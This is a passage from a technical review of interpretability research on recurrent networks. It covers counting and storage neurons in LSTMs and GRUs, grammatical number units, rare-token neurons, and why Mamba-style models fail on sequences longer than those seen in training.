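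With enough hidden units, models trained on every kind of data except uniform achieved perfect recall at all tested lengths, up to 300. Models trained on uniform data achieved it only up to length 10, even with 800 units.

The models trained on uniform data did worse than those trained on English, even though the 100 test words were as common as any others in the uniform data, which gave those models far more practice with them. The task itself evidently limited them, not their experience with particular words. Liu and colleagues hypothesise that patterns in language give a model partial ways to reduce its error, such as favouring frequent words, and that these help it start improving before it has learned that the answer is always the middle token. The results suggest that a model can learn to count and store mostly from common words and then apply the skill to rare ones.

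Failures could look very different on rare and common words. When models trained on shuffled words failed, they scored 0% on the rare words, below the 0.01% expected from random guessing among 10,000 words, because they predicted the most frequent words, which were never the right answer in this test. On ordinary text, those predictions would sometimes have been right, and a researcher could have mistaken this for weak recall.

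Accuracy on ordinary held-out text rose before accuracy on rare words. In the training run that Liu and colleagues plotted, accuracy on ordinary text reached 100%, dipped to about 95% around epoch 35 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and closely tracked accuracy on rare words from epoch 37. They interpret the dip as a possible switch from exploiting patterns to true recall. A study of the neurons just before the dip could have described a model that had perfect accuracy on ordinary text but did not yet use the same method for rare words.

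#### Counting neurons on rare words

Liu and colleagues examined how an LSTM with 100 hidden units solved the task. The model had been trained on ordinary text and recalled the middle token of 300-token sequences perfectly. They fitted a linear regression that used the cell state to predict how many tokens the model had read. On the rare-word test sequences, the whole cell state gave an $R^2$ of 0.998, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. The best single neuron, number 77, reached 0.919, and number 61 reached 0.901. In a randomly chosen test sequence, both neurons' values rose steadily up to the middle token and then fell almost to zero.

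A neuron that drops to zero halfway can't track the step number afterwards. Its $R^2$ over a whole sequence would be only about 0.2, so the reported values presumably cover the steps up to the middle. If so, neuron 77's $R^2$ of 0.919 means that a prediction of the step from that neuron alone would typically be off by about 12, while one from the whole cell state would be off by about 2. The model selects exactly the right token, so it must combine several neurons and probably uses them in ways that a linear regression misses.

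This is good evidence that a count can be readable on rare words in a model that learned from ordinary text. It is weaker evidence that the *same* neurons count for common and rare words, because Liu and colleagues report no $R^2$ on ordinary text for comparison.

The experiment is also limited because the researchers froze the embeddings and output weights at random values, which gave common and rare words equally good representations. This was sensible for studying memory, but it removed two of the main reasons rare tokens might fail in a normally trained model. The experiment does show that a random embedding can be enough to store and recover a word's identity, so a poorly trained embedding does not necessarily prevent a model from storing a word.

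All training and test sequences had the same length, so the counter always had to stop at the same step, but in the worked case the target changes with each request. Liu and colleagues wanted to know what LSTMs can learn, so they kept the best of three training runs. Typical models may therefore do worse.

Most importantly, they didn't intervene on the neurons. A neuron's activation could rise steadily without controlling when the model stores the token. They could have tested this by setting neurons 77 and 61 back by two steps and checking whether the model recalls a token two places later. Each neuron is imprecise, so the test would probably need more neurons.

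### Number neurons and unusual word combinations

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) intervened on individual neurons but did not sort the words by frequency. They studied an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, trained on Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 50,000 words. It had to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, as in "the boys near the car greet", where the nearest noun differs in number from the subject.

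The researchers set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn, and two stood out. Without unit 776, accuracy on sentences with a singular noun between a plural subject and its verb fell from 92.0% to 48.0%, about chance. Without unit 988, accuracy on the reverse pattern fell from 87.2% to 54.2%. Each unit mattered for only one grammatical number, so they called them the plural unit and the singular unit. They replicated the key findings in models with other random starts and settings.

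The test sentences came from small pools of words, including 20 nouns for subjects and objects and 15 verbs. Lakretz and colleagues chose the words so that no combination would be semantically odd. A second test set, taken from real text, had a more varied vocabulary. Removing the plural unit reduced accuracy on that set from 93.9% to 75.3%, but these accuracies are averages over all sentences, so the unit might still have failed on the rare words.

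In a different part of the study, the researchers looked for units that track sentence structure. They included word frequency as an additional variable and found that it had a negligible effect. This supports the result on sentence structure but does not show that the two number units work for rare nouns.

There is some reason to expect the number units to keep their role for rare nouns. Thousands of nouns share grammatical number, and the same two units could carry it for all of them. The weak point is recognizing that a rare noun is plural in the first place. A model with whole words as its vocabulary doesn't see the ending of "isthmuses" and has to learn from context that the word is plural. If it hasn't learned this, the plural unit never receives the right information, and a wrong verb isn't evidence about the unit's role. A researcher could check this with a short sentence in which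 the verb directly follows "isthmuses". If the model chooses the plural verb there, a failure in a longer sentence is more likely to be a memory problem. Pairing common nouns and verbs at random, to make grammatical but absurd sentences, would test unusual combinations separately from rare words.

The study found that in simple sentences such as "the boy greets the guy", removing either unit lowered accuracy by less than 10 percentage points, because other units carry number over short distances. A test using only such sentences would have missed both units. The researchers also found that the two units almost always held the right number even when the model chose the wrong verb, and they suspect interference from the short-distance units. Judging the two units by the model's errors would therefore have made their role look less reliable than it was.

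In a follow-up, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) tested the role on new sentence structures. They found similar units in an Italian LSTM, for gender as well as number, and reasoned that such a small mechanism could hold only one long-distance subject at a time. In "the boys that the father under the tree watches know the farmers", the units would already be tracking "boys" and could not also track "father". The model handled the outer subject but did worse than chance on the inner one, whereas human readers stayed above chance. The units still held a subject's number as before, so the role was still correct. The researchers had predicted from the mechanism where it would fall short, which is more informative than predicting that "it may fail on unfamiliar inputs".

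### Rare-token neurons in transformers

Several studies from 2025 examined whether transformers have neurons that specialise in rare tokens. The neurons studied are in the last feed-forward layer and carry no information from one step to the next, so the results are useful only as a comparison for recurrent models.

In *Emergent Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) replaced each neuron's value with its average and measured how much the model's loss on rare tokens changed. In a model with 410 million parameters, 1.7% of the neurons had an effect well above the trend for the others. The paper describes these as a coordinated group of neurons that tend to be active together, but its appendix gives correlations of only 0.004 to 0.052 within the groups, compared with −0.007 to 0.017 for random neurons. In one of the five models, the random neurons were more strongly correlated than either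 rare-token group.

Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, again found neurons with an unusually large influence on rare tokens but no sign that they form clusters. Modularity, which measures how far neurons fall into groups more closely linked internally than to one another, was 0.03 to 0.11 for the rare-token neurons and 0.04 to 0.09 for random ones. Liu notes that the findings are correlational.

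*Distributed Specialization* tries to reconcile the two positions by proposing that the neurons are coordinated but not clustered. However, modularity was higher for the rare-token neurons (0.27 to 0.39) than for random ones (0.15 to 0.19) in all five models, though the difference was statistically significant in only one. If there were no real difference and the models were independent, all five would show higher modularity for the rare-token neurons only about once in 32 tries. Two of the models belong to one family and three to another, so they are not fully independent, but "no clustering" still seems too strong a conclusion.

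Part of the disagreement may come from the methods. *No Clustering, No Routing* linked neurons by correlation, while *Distributed Specialization* used mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships. The definition of "rare" also changed, from the less frequent half of tokens in *Emergent Specialization* to the least frequent 15%, excluding the very rarest, in *Distributed Specialization*. The three papers share a first author and study the same two model families, so their agreement that some neurons matter unusually much for rare tokens is not independent confirmation.

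The closest counterpart in the worked case would be the outputting neurons, which also act directly on the next token's scores. A researcher could rank all of a GRU's neurons by their effect on common tokens, and then by their effect on rare ones. Neurons that rank high only for rare tokens would be missing from any set found on the 50 common tokens, and would be the first candidates to add if the transfer test failed.

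## Testing longer positions in small networks: counting and storage

A counting neuron in a GRU has to fit its whole count between −1 and 1. Suppose one neuron climbs from −0.9 to 0.9 in 13 steps. It moves by

$$\frac{0.9 - (-0.9)}{13} \approx 0.14$$

per step. To reach 0.9 after 40 steps at the same rate, it would have to start near −4.6, which is impossible for a GRU neuron. Even position 14 would need a start slightly below −1.

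The rate is an assumption, because Lee and colleagues report a steady rise averaged over a group of neurons, and individual neurons may rise more slowly. Overall accuracy shows that the model usually succeeds beyond position 13, so it must have some way of counting that far, but it may not use the neurons found at positions 1 to 13.

### Three ways to count past 13

The neurons may change more slowly. A neuron that changed by 0.045 per step could cover 40 steps, but its values at neighbouring counts would be only a third as far apart. A small disturbance would more easily make the token come a step early or late, unless the model averaged over many neurons.

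Several groups of neurons could also change one after another. One group's values might rise as the number of remaining steps falls from 40 to 27, then stay at their highest while a second group's values rise. The group found at positions 1 to 13 would change last, starting when about 13 steps remained.

A model might also keep count without any steadily rising neurons, and a search for such neurons would then miss the mechanism. Dräger found a mechanism of this kind in small linear state-space models trained to copy a sequence several times and then stop. Their hidden state consists of 64 pairs of numbers, and each pair rotates by a fixed angle at every step. The pairs' effects on the score of the end token cancel out during copying and add up near the stopping time. When Dräger rotated the count signal in each pair by a separate random angle, at least 99.9% of the copied symbols were still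 correct, but only 1.5% to 4.7% of runs stopped at the right step.

An intervention at two different times could tell these possibilities apart in a GRU that handles position 40. The researcher sets the original counting neurons back by two steps, once with 30 steps left and once with 5 left. These are the predictions:

| How the model counts | Set back with 30 steps left | Set back with 5 steps left |
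|---|---|---|
| Slower neurons | Token two steps late | Token two steps late |
| Groups that take turns | No delay | Token two steps late |
| No climbing neurons | No delay | Little or no delay |

The finding of no delay with 30 steps left needs a second check. If the neurons' values are barely changing at that point, replacing them with their values from two steps earlier has almost no effect. The researcher should then repeat the search on states with 20 to 40 steps left. If different groups of neurons are active at different stages, the search should find a different group, and setting that group back two steps should delay the token.

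### Why an LSTM can count without limit

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, showed that the limit on GRU values separates two designs that researchers often treat as interchangeable. An LSTM updates its cell state by

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$$

The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell value remains, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate $\tilde{c}_t$ the cell adds. If both gates are 1, a candidate of 1 raises the cell value by exactly 1, and a candidate of −1 lowers it by 1. The cell value has no upper limit, so it can reach 500 while the gates simply stay at the top of their range.

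In a GRU, one gate controls both how much of its old value a neuron keeps and how much of the new candidate value it adds, so the neuron's value changes by $(1 - z_t)(\tilde{h}_t - h_{t-1})$. Suppose the candidate is 1 and the neuron's value must rise by 0.14 at every step. The update gate must be about 0.93 when the neuron is at −0.9 and fall to about 0.42 for the last step up to 0.9. If the gate stayed at 0.93, each step would be smaller than the one before. A GRU therefore needs precise intermediate gate values to count evenly, and Weiss and colleagues argue that these are harder to learn and maintain in training.

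They tested this with networks of 10 hidden units that had to recognise two kinds of string. An $a^nb^n$ string has some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, and an $a^nb^nc^n$ string then adds the same number of c's.

| Network and string | Largest $n$ in training | Where errors begin | Where it rejects correct strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, $a^nb^n$ | 100 | Above 256 | Above 256 |
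| GRU, $a^nb^n$ | 100 | Above 38: also accepts one extra b | Above 198 |
| LSTM, $a^nb^nc^n$ | 50 | Around 100: also accepts one extra b | Above 120 |
| GRU, $a^nb^nc^n$ | 50 | By 9: accepts 9 a's, 10 b's and 12 c's | Above 63 |

The GRU made errors well inside its training range. The training data may have hidden these errors, because the researchers made incorrect strings by choosing the number of each letter independently. If they drew evenly from 1 to 100, only about 1 in 100 incorrect $a^nb^n$ strings had exactly one b too many. The final test used strings that were correct or off by a few letters, with $n$ up to about 200 for the first kind and 150 for the second. The LSTM scored 100% and 98.6%, and the GRU scored 87.0% and 86.9%. A test of counting neurons should also check for outputs that are one step early or late, since a coarse test can miss them.

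These results don't rule out a GRU that counts to 40. The theoretical limit applies to unbounded counting with a single neuron, and the GRU in the table accepted correct strings up to $n = 198$. A group of neurons could also represent a count less directly.

Weiss and colleagues examined one such scheme, a binary counter in which a positive neuron stands for 1 and a negative neuron for 0. They proved that a simple tanh network cannot have a counter of three or more digits that goes up on one input symbol and down on another. For each symbol, the network adds a fixed amount to each neuron before applying tanh. The counter must be able to go from 1 (001) up to 2 (010) or down to 0 (000), so the middle neuron must receive more from the "up" symbol than from the "down" symbol. But the counter must also be able to go from 3 (011) up to 4 (100) or down to 2 (010), which requires the middle neuron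 to receive less from "up" than from "down", contradicting the first requirement.

The proof doesn't cover GRUs, and token positioning only requires counting down. Weiss and colleagues leave open the possibility that a tanh network could count in one direction with the help of extra neurons. They argue informally that training on short counts would not teach a network to carry into digits it has never used. If that is right, a GRU might count in binary up to its longest training position and fail soon afterwards.

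### Counters that drift

An LSTM can count without limit, but training doesn't necessarily produce an exact counter. El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022), in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, trained networks with a single hidden unit to track whether every bracket in a sequence had been closed. They trained the networks on sequences of 2 to 50 brackets, then tested ten networks of each type on sequences of up to 1,000. The ReLU network in the table is a simple recurrent network whose values can't be negative but have no upper limit.

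| Network | Sequences correct, length 2–50 | Sequences correct, length 52–100 | Average position of first error, length 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100% | 100% | 917 |
| ReLU | 97.5% | 74.2% | 872 |
| GRU | 100% | 92.5% | 473 |

The ReLU figures overstate how well that design usually performs, because the researchers kept only the best 10 of 30 networks. Only one network of any type, a ReLU, got any of the longest sequences entirely right, and it did so for 4% of them.

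The LSTMs failed because their gates came close to 1 without reaching it. Suppose the forget gate is 0.9999 and each bracket adds or subtracts exactly 1. After 25 opening and 25 closing brackets, the counter is at −0.06 instead of 0, which is easy to read as zero. After 500 of each, it is at about −24, having crossed zero around position 976. A sequence 20 times as long produces nearly 400 times the error because the gate shrinks a larger count over more steps. Training on sequences of 50 brackets does little to correct the gate, since the error at that length is so small.

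The real networks failed in a similar way. On sequences of 500 opening and 500 closing brackets, most LSTMs made their first error shortly before position 1,000. The GRUs failed soon after the closing brackets began, when the count was highest. Both types did better on sequences of the same length in which the count returned to zero more often. Performance therefore depends on how high the network has to count as well as how long it runs. In token positioning, the two rise together, since a request for position 40 requires the network to count to 40 and run for 40 steps.

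Performance on short sequences only roughly predicted how far a network could count. El-Naggar and colleagues compared 60 LSTMs, 60 GRUs and 60 ReLU networks, saved at different stages of training. The loss on held-out short sequences explained 51% of the variation in the position of the first error for LSTMs, 22% for GRUs and 9% for ReLU networks. Longer training didn't produce an LSTM that could handle 1,000 tokens.

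Drift also occurs in networks without gates. *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences* (2023) derives the exact conditions under which a linear recurrent network counts correctly. Trained networks came close to these conditions without fully meeting them, and came closer when trained on longer sequences.

All these networks are far smaller than the one in the worked case, where a group of neurons holds the count. Averaging over a group would reduce random errors in individual neurons, but it would not reduce a leak they all share.

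### Counting in newer recurrent designs

The same weakness appears in some recent designs. Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues (2026), in *On Subquadratic Architectures*, trained several models on sequences of 128 symbols and tested them on 2,048. On $a^nb^n$, Mamba-2's accuracy fell from 100% to 24.1%, while a version of xLSTM, which is based on the LSTM, still reached 89.2%. Some of the researchers helped create xLSTM, but they had predicted this difference from the models' equations.

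The equations tie together how much Mamba-2 adds and how much it forgets, which Hartl and colleagues compare to a GRU. In their notation, a quantity $u$ that depends on the current input sets both gates:

$$i = \ln(1 + e^u), \qquad f = (1 - \sigma(u))^a, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f = e^{-a i}$$

The number $a$ is learned and can't be negative. Whenever the model adds an amount $i$, it also multiplies the old total by $e^{-ai}$. If $a = 0.01$ and the model adds 1 each time, the total is about 47 after 64 additions and 99.8 after 500, and the next 524 additions raise it only to 100.5. With $a = 0$ the total would grow without limit, but that part of the model could never discard old information. This could explain the failure, but the experiment measured only accuracy, so the cause is unproven.

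Two results from Dräger test more directly whether a mechanism found at low counts holds at higher ones. In the first, five tanh networks were trained to make between one and six copies of an eight-symbol sequence, and four learned every count. In two of these four, states with the same number of steps left were similar regardless of how many copies had been requested, and shifting the state by one copy made the network stop one copy early at every count. In the other two, states at high counts still depended substantially on the number requested. A mechanism that holds at low counts can therefore become less uniform at higher ones even within the trained range, at least in networks without gates.

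In the second result, Dräger trained linear state-space models to make two, three or four copies, then found a direction in the hidden state that controls the number of copies. Moving the state along this direction made the unchanged models produce one to five copies, but they failed at six. Five copies are 40 symbols, eight more than the longest training output. This shows that the models could run a longer count than training required once the count was set. It doesn't show that the direction extrapolates by itself, because Dräger included five copies when fitting it.

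In the worked case, a request for position 40 contains 40 as a token. If no training line was that long, the GRU never learned what this token means as a position, and it may fail before it starts to count. To test the counter itself, a researcher would have to set its starting state directly.

### Two ways to store a sequence

Storage has a different limit. A storing neuron doesn't need a new value at every step, but a network that stores several tokens has to keep them distinct. Csordás and colleagues studied this in the GRUs mentioned earlier, which repeat up to nine random tokens drawn from 30 symbols. At the end of the input, the hidden state must contain every token and its position.

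One solution is to give each position its own *subspace*, a set of directions in the hidden state that can be individual neurons or combinations of neurons. To look for these subspaces, the researchers learned a rotation of the hidden state and assigned each rotated coordinate to at most one position. They then copied the coordinates for chosen positions from one run into another, as in the swap test already described. In a variant, each subspace held a pair of neighbouring tokens. Pairs are useful because the GRU receives its previous output as input. If it has just output "d", it can use the stored pair that begins with "d" to output the second token.

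The other solution uses the same directions for every position and distinguishes positions by size. In a toy model that Csordás and colleagues built to illustrate this, the hidden state after the input is

$$h = x_1 + 0.4\,x_2 + 0.4^2\,x_3 + \dots$$

where $x_k$ is the vector for the token at position $k$. All the later terms together have a weight of at most 0.67, so the first token dominates and the output layer picks it. The model then receives that token as input and subtracts it from the state, which leaves the second token as the largest. The researchers call this an onion representation, because the model removes one layer at a time.

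To test whether trained GRUs store tokens this way, the researchers learned a vector for each symbol and a scale for each position. They replaced a stored token by subtracting its vector and adding the new token's vector, both at the scale for that position. The table shows how often each intervention produced the intended output.

| Neurons in the GRU | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
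| Accuracy without intervention | 95% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Separate subspace for each token | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Separate subspace for each pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Same directions, different sizes | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The evidence that the smallest networks store tokens by size is a high score in the last row combined with almost total failure in the two rows above it. The last row alone isn't enough, because the intervention also works in the large networks. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the large networks' gates close one after another, which a set of different scales can imitate. The single-token test is harder than the other two because it replaces about half of the tokens at once instead of one.

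Csordás and colleagues attribute the way the small networks store sequences partly to a lack of space. They write that storing every symbol at every position separately would require 300 directions in a 64-dimensional space. But 30 symbols at nine positions would require 270 directions, and 300 would correspond to ten positions. They don't explain the difference, which may be a mistake. Both numbers are far above 64, so the difference doesn't affect their argument.

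Another experiment weakens the explanation that small networks use storage by size because they lack room. GRUs of 64 neurons trained without feeding the previous output back in repeated the sequences perfectly, and the intervention on pairs worked 95% of the time. Networks of that size can therefore store the sequence in separate subspaces. The feedback seems to matter at least as much as the lack of room, since storage by size depends on removing each token after outputting it.

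This makes storage by size unlikely in the worked case. That model has only one requested token to hold, and it still places the token correctly when random words replace its previous outputs. The swap results are also a reason not to look only for individual neurons, because a token may be stored in a combination of neurons that no list of neuron numbers describes well.

### How rare is position 9?

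Each sequence length from 1 to 9 was equally likely in training, so position $k$ occurs in a share

$$\frac{10-k}{9}$$

of sequences. That is 100% for position 1, 56% for position 5 and 11% for position 9. With a million training sequences, position 9 still occurred about 111,000 times, so the GRUs had plenty of practice. But it supplied only 1 in 45 of all the tokens, which gives it little weight in an average.

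The 48-neuron networks got 95% of sequences right, but if all their errors fell on nine-token sequences, they failed on 45% of those. The single-token intervention test replaced each position with a probability of one half, so it involved position 9 in about 5.6% of runs. The 512-neuron networks scored 91% on this test, which they could have done even if every swap at position 9 had failed. A score for each position would show whether the storage scheme works as well at position 9 as at earlier positions.

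### What might happen at position 10

Csordás and colleagues didn't test sequences longer than nine tokens, so what follows is inference from the two schemes.

In a large GRU with separate subspaces, the gates freeze a different part of the hidden state at each position. Training never required the network to set aside a part for a tenth token, so it might ignore that token or write it over the ninth, while the first eight remain intact. Accuracy would then drop sharply at position 10, but the neurons that store earlier positions could keep their roles in the longer sequence.

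Storage by size could extend further, since the tenth token might enter at the next smaller scale. In the toy model, where the first token has a weight of 1, the tenth would have a weight of $0.4^9$, or about 0.0003. With 32-bit numbers, rounding would erase a token at around position 20. With the less precise 16-bit format bf16, rounding would erase the eighth token in a single coordinate. Csordás and colleagues found that trained GRUs coped with bf16, and suggest that many coordinates together make up for the imprecision of each.

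But a trained GRU might not continue the pattern. Its gates learned to close over nine steps, and if they stop closing after that, the ninth and tenth tokens would enter at the same scale and interfere. One wrong token could also cause errors in the rest of the output, because the network would subtract the wrong vector.

A researcher could test longer positions by giving the trained networks sequences of 10 to 13 tokens and measuring accuracy at each position. They could also apply the original interventions to positions 1 to 9 of these sequences to see whether the networks still use the known storage.

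### Holding one token for longer

In the worked case, the GRU stores one token, and a later "position" instead means a longer wait. If a storing neuron's update gate is 0.99, as in the earlier example, only 67% of its value remains after 40 steps unless something replenishes it. The storing neurons might therefore fail at position 40 even if the counting neurons work, and a simple request for position 40 tests both counting and storage.

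Repeatedly setting the counter back would test storage separately from counting. The researcher requests "moon" at position 10. Each time the count reaches three steps left, they replace the counting neurons' values with those from when six steps were left. Ten replacements move the expected output to position 40, though the count stays within the analysed range and the model never reads an unfamiliar number. Lee and colleagues found that setting the counter back by three steps worked about 99% of the time, so ten replacements should succeed in roughly 90% of runs if errors are independent and the model keeps the word stored.

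If another word appears at position 40 in most runs, the stored token has probably faded. The researcher could check this by restoring the storing neurons' original values one step before the output. If "moon" then appears, the neurons still had the right role at position 40 but had not kept their values long enough.

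## Testing longer positions in large recurrent language models

A recurrent model uses the same weights at every position. If a head has its usual effect at position 800 but not at position 8,000, then either the head must be receiving different values or the rest of the network must be combining its output with different values.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a later layer classifies a subject as plural when a sum over the state is above 1. The sum averages 2 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones, and everything else in the state adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The layer then misclassifies about 2% of subjects. If the noise doubles, it misclassifies about 16%, even though the head that holds the subject's number works as before.

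A change of about this size occurs in the small Mamba-2 model mentioned earlier, which has 130 million parameters. The standard deviation of its state almost doubles between position 2,048, the end of its training range, and position 8,192. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu's explanation, which they call the *unexplored states hypothesis*, is that training never included such states. They add that the model must have trained long enough to overfit to the states that training did include.

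### Perplexity at each position

To find where a model starts to fail, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu compute perplexity separately for every position $t$:

$$\text{perplexity}(t) = \exp\left(\mathbb{E}\left[-\log q(x_t \mid x_0, \dots, x_{t-1})\right]\right)$$

Here $q$ is the probability the model gives to the actual token $x_t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many texts. Perplexity normally falls over the first part of a text as the model gains context. They say that a model generalises to a longer length if, after reaching its lowest perplexity within the training range, it never exceeds that value.

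Many large recurrent models perform badly on sequences longer than those they were trained on. In *LongMamba*, Ye, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested three models with 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters that had been trained on sequences of 2,000 or 4,000 tokens. On books, perplexity rose above 40 once the sequence passed 10,000 tokens.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu found that training on longer sequences helped models handle later positions, and that larger models needed longer sequences. More training on short sequences made models worse at later positions. A Mamba-2 model with 85 million parameters, trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, began to fail at later positions only after it had trained on more than 7.5 times the amount of text that a standard rule recommends for its size. A neuron role that holds at late positions in an early checkpoint may therefore fail there in the finished model.

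### The change comes from a few heads

The doubling in the 130-million-parameter model was measured across the whole state. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu also looked at layers and heads separately and found that the spread of some heads kept growing past position 2,048, while most heads behaved normally. A role could therefore fail in one head but still hold in a neighbouring one. A role in a stable head could also fail if a later layer combines that head's output with an unstable head's.

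Large state values are not harmful in themselves. After the extra training described below, the model had a larger state at almost every position and still worked on long inputs. In two of the plotted heads, the spread was sometimes larger than before, but it was steadier at positions beyond the training length.

### How far early tokens still affect the output

A model could handle long texts well by using only the most recent 2,048 tokens, since it trained on sequences of that length. A recurrent model has no simple way to do this, because its state also contains traces of everything earlier. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu measure the effect of those traces by comparing the model's predictions with and without the first $t$ tokens:

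$$\text{EffRem}_T(t) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{v} \left| q(v \mid x_{0:T}) - q(v \mid x_{t:T}) \right|$$

The sum is over all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary. This measure, *Effective Remembrance*, is 0 if removing the first $t$ tokens doesn't change the prediction and 1 if the two predictions have no overlap. If the model gives "moon" 70% and "dust" 30% after the full text, but gives each 50% after the shortened text, the value is 0.2.

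Removing just the earliest tokens substantially changed the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model's prediction at position 8,192, although in ordinary text a few tokens from thousands of positions ago should hardly affect the next word. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu conclude that the model had overfitted to states that arise early in a text, when there is no previous context.

The measure covers the whole model, so it can't show which heads are responsible, but it can show a researcher which tokens to examine. If the value is near 0 for the first 6,000 tokens of an 8,000-token text, those tokens have little influence on the prediction and are less likely to make a role fail.

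### Training that starts from a used state

Models such as Mamba normally start each training sequence with a state of zeros. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu continued the training of existing models from other starting states, keeping the sequences at their original length. They tried four kinds of starting state on Mamba-2 models with 370 million, 780 million and 1.3 billion parameters, for 100 steps each:

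| Starting state | Result |
|---|---|
| Random noise with one fixed spread | Slight improvement in the smallest model only |
| Random noise matched to each head's mean and variance | Large improvement in the two smaller models, but failure in the largest |
| Final state of a different sequence | All three work up to 32,000 tokens |
| Final state of the preceding part of the same text | All three work up to 32,000 tokens |

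The third method is *State Passing*. In one case in ten, the model still starts from a state of zeros, so that it keeps its ability to begin a text. With 500 training steps, about 0.1% of the original training, State Passing extended the working length from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. It also reduced the influence of distant tokens on the output.

State Passing worked about as well as continuing the same text, so the model had to be trained on the kinds of state that long texts produce, but not on connected long texts. Matched noise failed in the largest model, which suggests that realistic states also depend on how values in different parts of the state vary together. The mean and variance for each head do not capture this.

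A model that ignored tokens further back than its training length would still have steady perplexity, so Buitrago Ruiz and Gu also tested tasks that need distant information. A 45-million-parameter model trained to copy sequences of 50 to 100 tokens got 27% of characters right on sequences of 300 tokens, and 47% with State Passing. Another task was to repeat a number hidden in long filler text. The 780-million-parameter model, fine-tuned on 2,048-token examples with matched noise as its starting state, did this perfectly at 256,000 tokens.

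### States that are too large to need forgetting

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stuffed Mamba*, offer another explanation for the same failures, which is that some heads hardly forget anything. In a Mamba-2 head, the share of the first token's contribution that survives at step $t$ is the product of all the decay factors $\alpha_t$ since that token. In one layer of the 370-million-parameter model, three of the first eight heads still retained more than 99.7% of that contribution after 8,000 tokens.

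As in linear attention, a head that retrieves one stored token also picks up interference from every other token whose label overlaps. Each label is a list of 128 numbers, so at most 128 labels can be fully separate, and interference grows as tokens accumulate. Chen and colleagues found that Mamba-2 models other than the smallest could recall a hidden number almost perfectly within 8,000 tokens but did poorly or failed completely beyond 16,000, even when the number was recent. Losing old information would not by itself explain the failure to recall recent numbers.

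In a second experiment, they made existing models forget more, without any training. One method multiplied each $\alpha_t$ by a further 0.9999 and reduced the amount of new content by a quarter. The extra factor alone leaves 44% of a token's contribution after 8,192 steps and 4% after 32,768. Another method subtracted what remained of older tokens from the state. Both methods improved predictions at late positions, but the first made predictions worse on short texts.

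Chen and colleagues attribute the lack of forgetting to a state that is too large for the training length. If everything in a training sequence fits into the state, the model gains little by learning to discard any of it. They trained models with different state sizes and found that the training length needed to learn forgetting was

$$T_{\text{forget}} = 5.172\,N_S - 4.469$$

with $N_S$ in millions of state values and $T_{\text{forget}}$ in thousands of tokens. For the 370-million-parameter model, which has 12.9 million state values, this gives about 62,000 tokens. For the 780-million-parameter model it gives about 95,000, but they report that this model still generalised poorly at training lengths below 128,000. Either the relationship is not quite linear for larger states or they tried no length between those two.

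### Comparing the two explanations

In both explanations, the cause is training on sequences that are too short, and both research groups found that further training on short sequences made performance at late positions worse. The explanations also overlap because a state that forgets nothing keeps reaching new values. If a head kept everything and added an independent random amount at each step, the variance of its state would grow in proportion to the number of steps. Its standard deviation would then be $\sqrt{8192/2048} = 2$ times as large at position 8,192 as at 2,048. The measured increase was slightly less than double. Words in a text aren't independent, so the match may be a coincidence, but we would expect it if a few heads that barely forget account for most of the spread.

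If Chen and colleagues are right, fixing the problem requires training sequences long enough to overload the model's state, but Buitrago Ruiz and Gu fixed models with 2,048-token sequences, which suggests that realistic starting states are enough. This doesn't settle the matter, because Chen and colleagues also carried the state over from one training sequence to the next by default and still found that length mattered. They used a different test, which required the loss on million-token inputs to stay within twice its highest value in the trained range, so a model that passes at 128,000 tokens could still fail theirs.

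Removing old content from the state can't decide between the explanations either. It reduces the interference and also returns the state to familiar values.

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Modulation*, explain more mathematically why some states grow. If a head keeps a fixed share $\lambda$ of its state at each step and receives independent inputs, the state's average squared size levels off at $1/(1-\lambda^2)$ times that of a single input. This factor is about 5 for $\lambda = 0.9$ and about 5,000 for $\lambda = 0.9999$. With $\lambda = 0.9999$, the state takes tens of thousands of steps to level off, so it would still be growing at position 2,048. Lu and colleagues propose adjusting the learned matrix that sets these rates, and report that this lets the model handle longer inputs in cases where adjusting its step sizes does not.

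### Channels that stop covering the whole input

The nearest published case of a unit's role failing with length comes from Ye and colleagues. For one channel of a Mamba model, the influence of token $j$ on the output at step $i$ is

$$\alpha_{i,j} = C_i^\top \left(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i} \bar{A}_k\right) \bar{B}_j$$

where $\bar{B}_j$ determines how much of the token enters the state, the product gives the share that survives until step $i$, and $C_i$ determines how the channel reads it out. A channel's reach is the stretch of text over which this influence is larger than 0.001. Most channels in a 130-million-parameter Mamba had a short reach. Others, which Ye and colleagues call *global channels*, covered nearly the whole input at the training length of 2,000 tokens. On a text of 16,000 tokens, the same channels no longer did.

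The cause is in the product. Each factor has the form $\bar{A}_k = \exp(\Delta_k A)$, where $A$ is a negative learned number and $\Delta_k$ is a positive step size that depends on the current token. Over a text of length $L$, the factors multiply to

$$\prod_{k=1}^{L} \bar{A}_k = \exp\left(A \sum_{k=1}^{L} \Delta_k\right)$$

The sum grows with every token, so the surviving share of the first token's contribution shrinks exponentially. At the same average rate, a channel that keeps 90% of that contribution over 2,000 tokens keeps $0.9^8 = 43\%$ over 16,000, while a channel that keeps 5% over 2,000 tokens keeps about 0.000000004% over 16,000.

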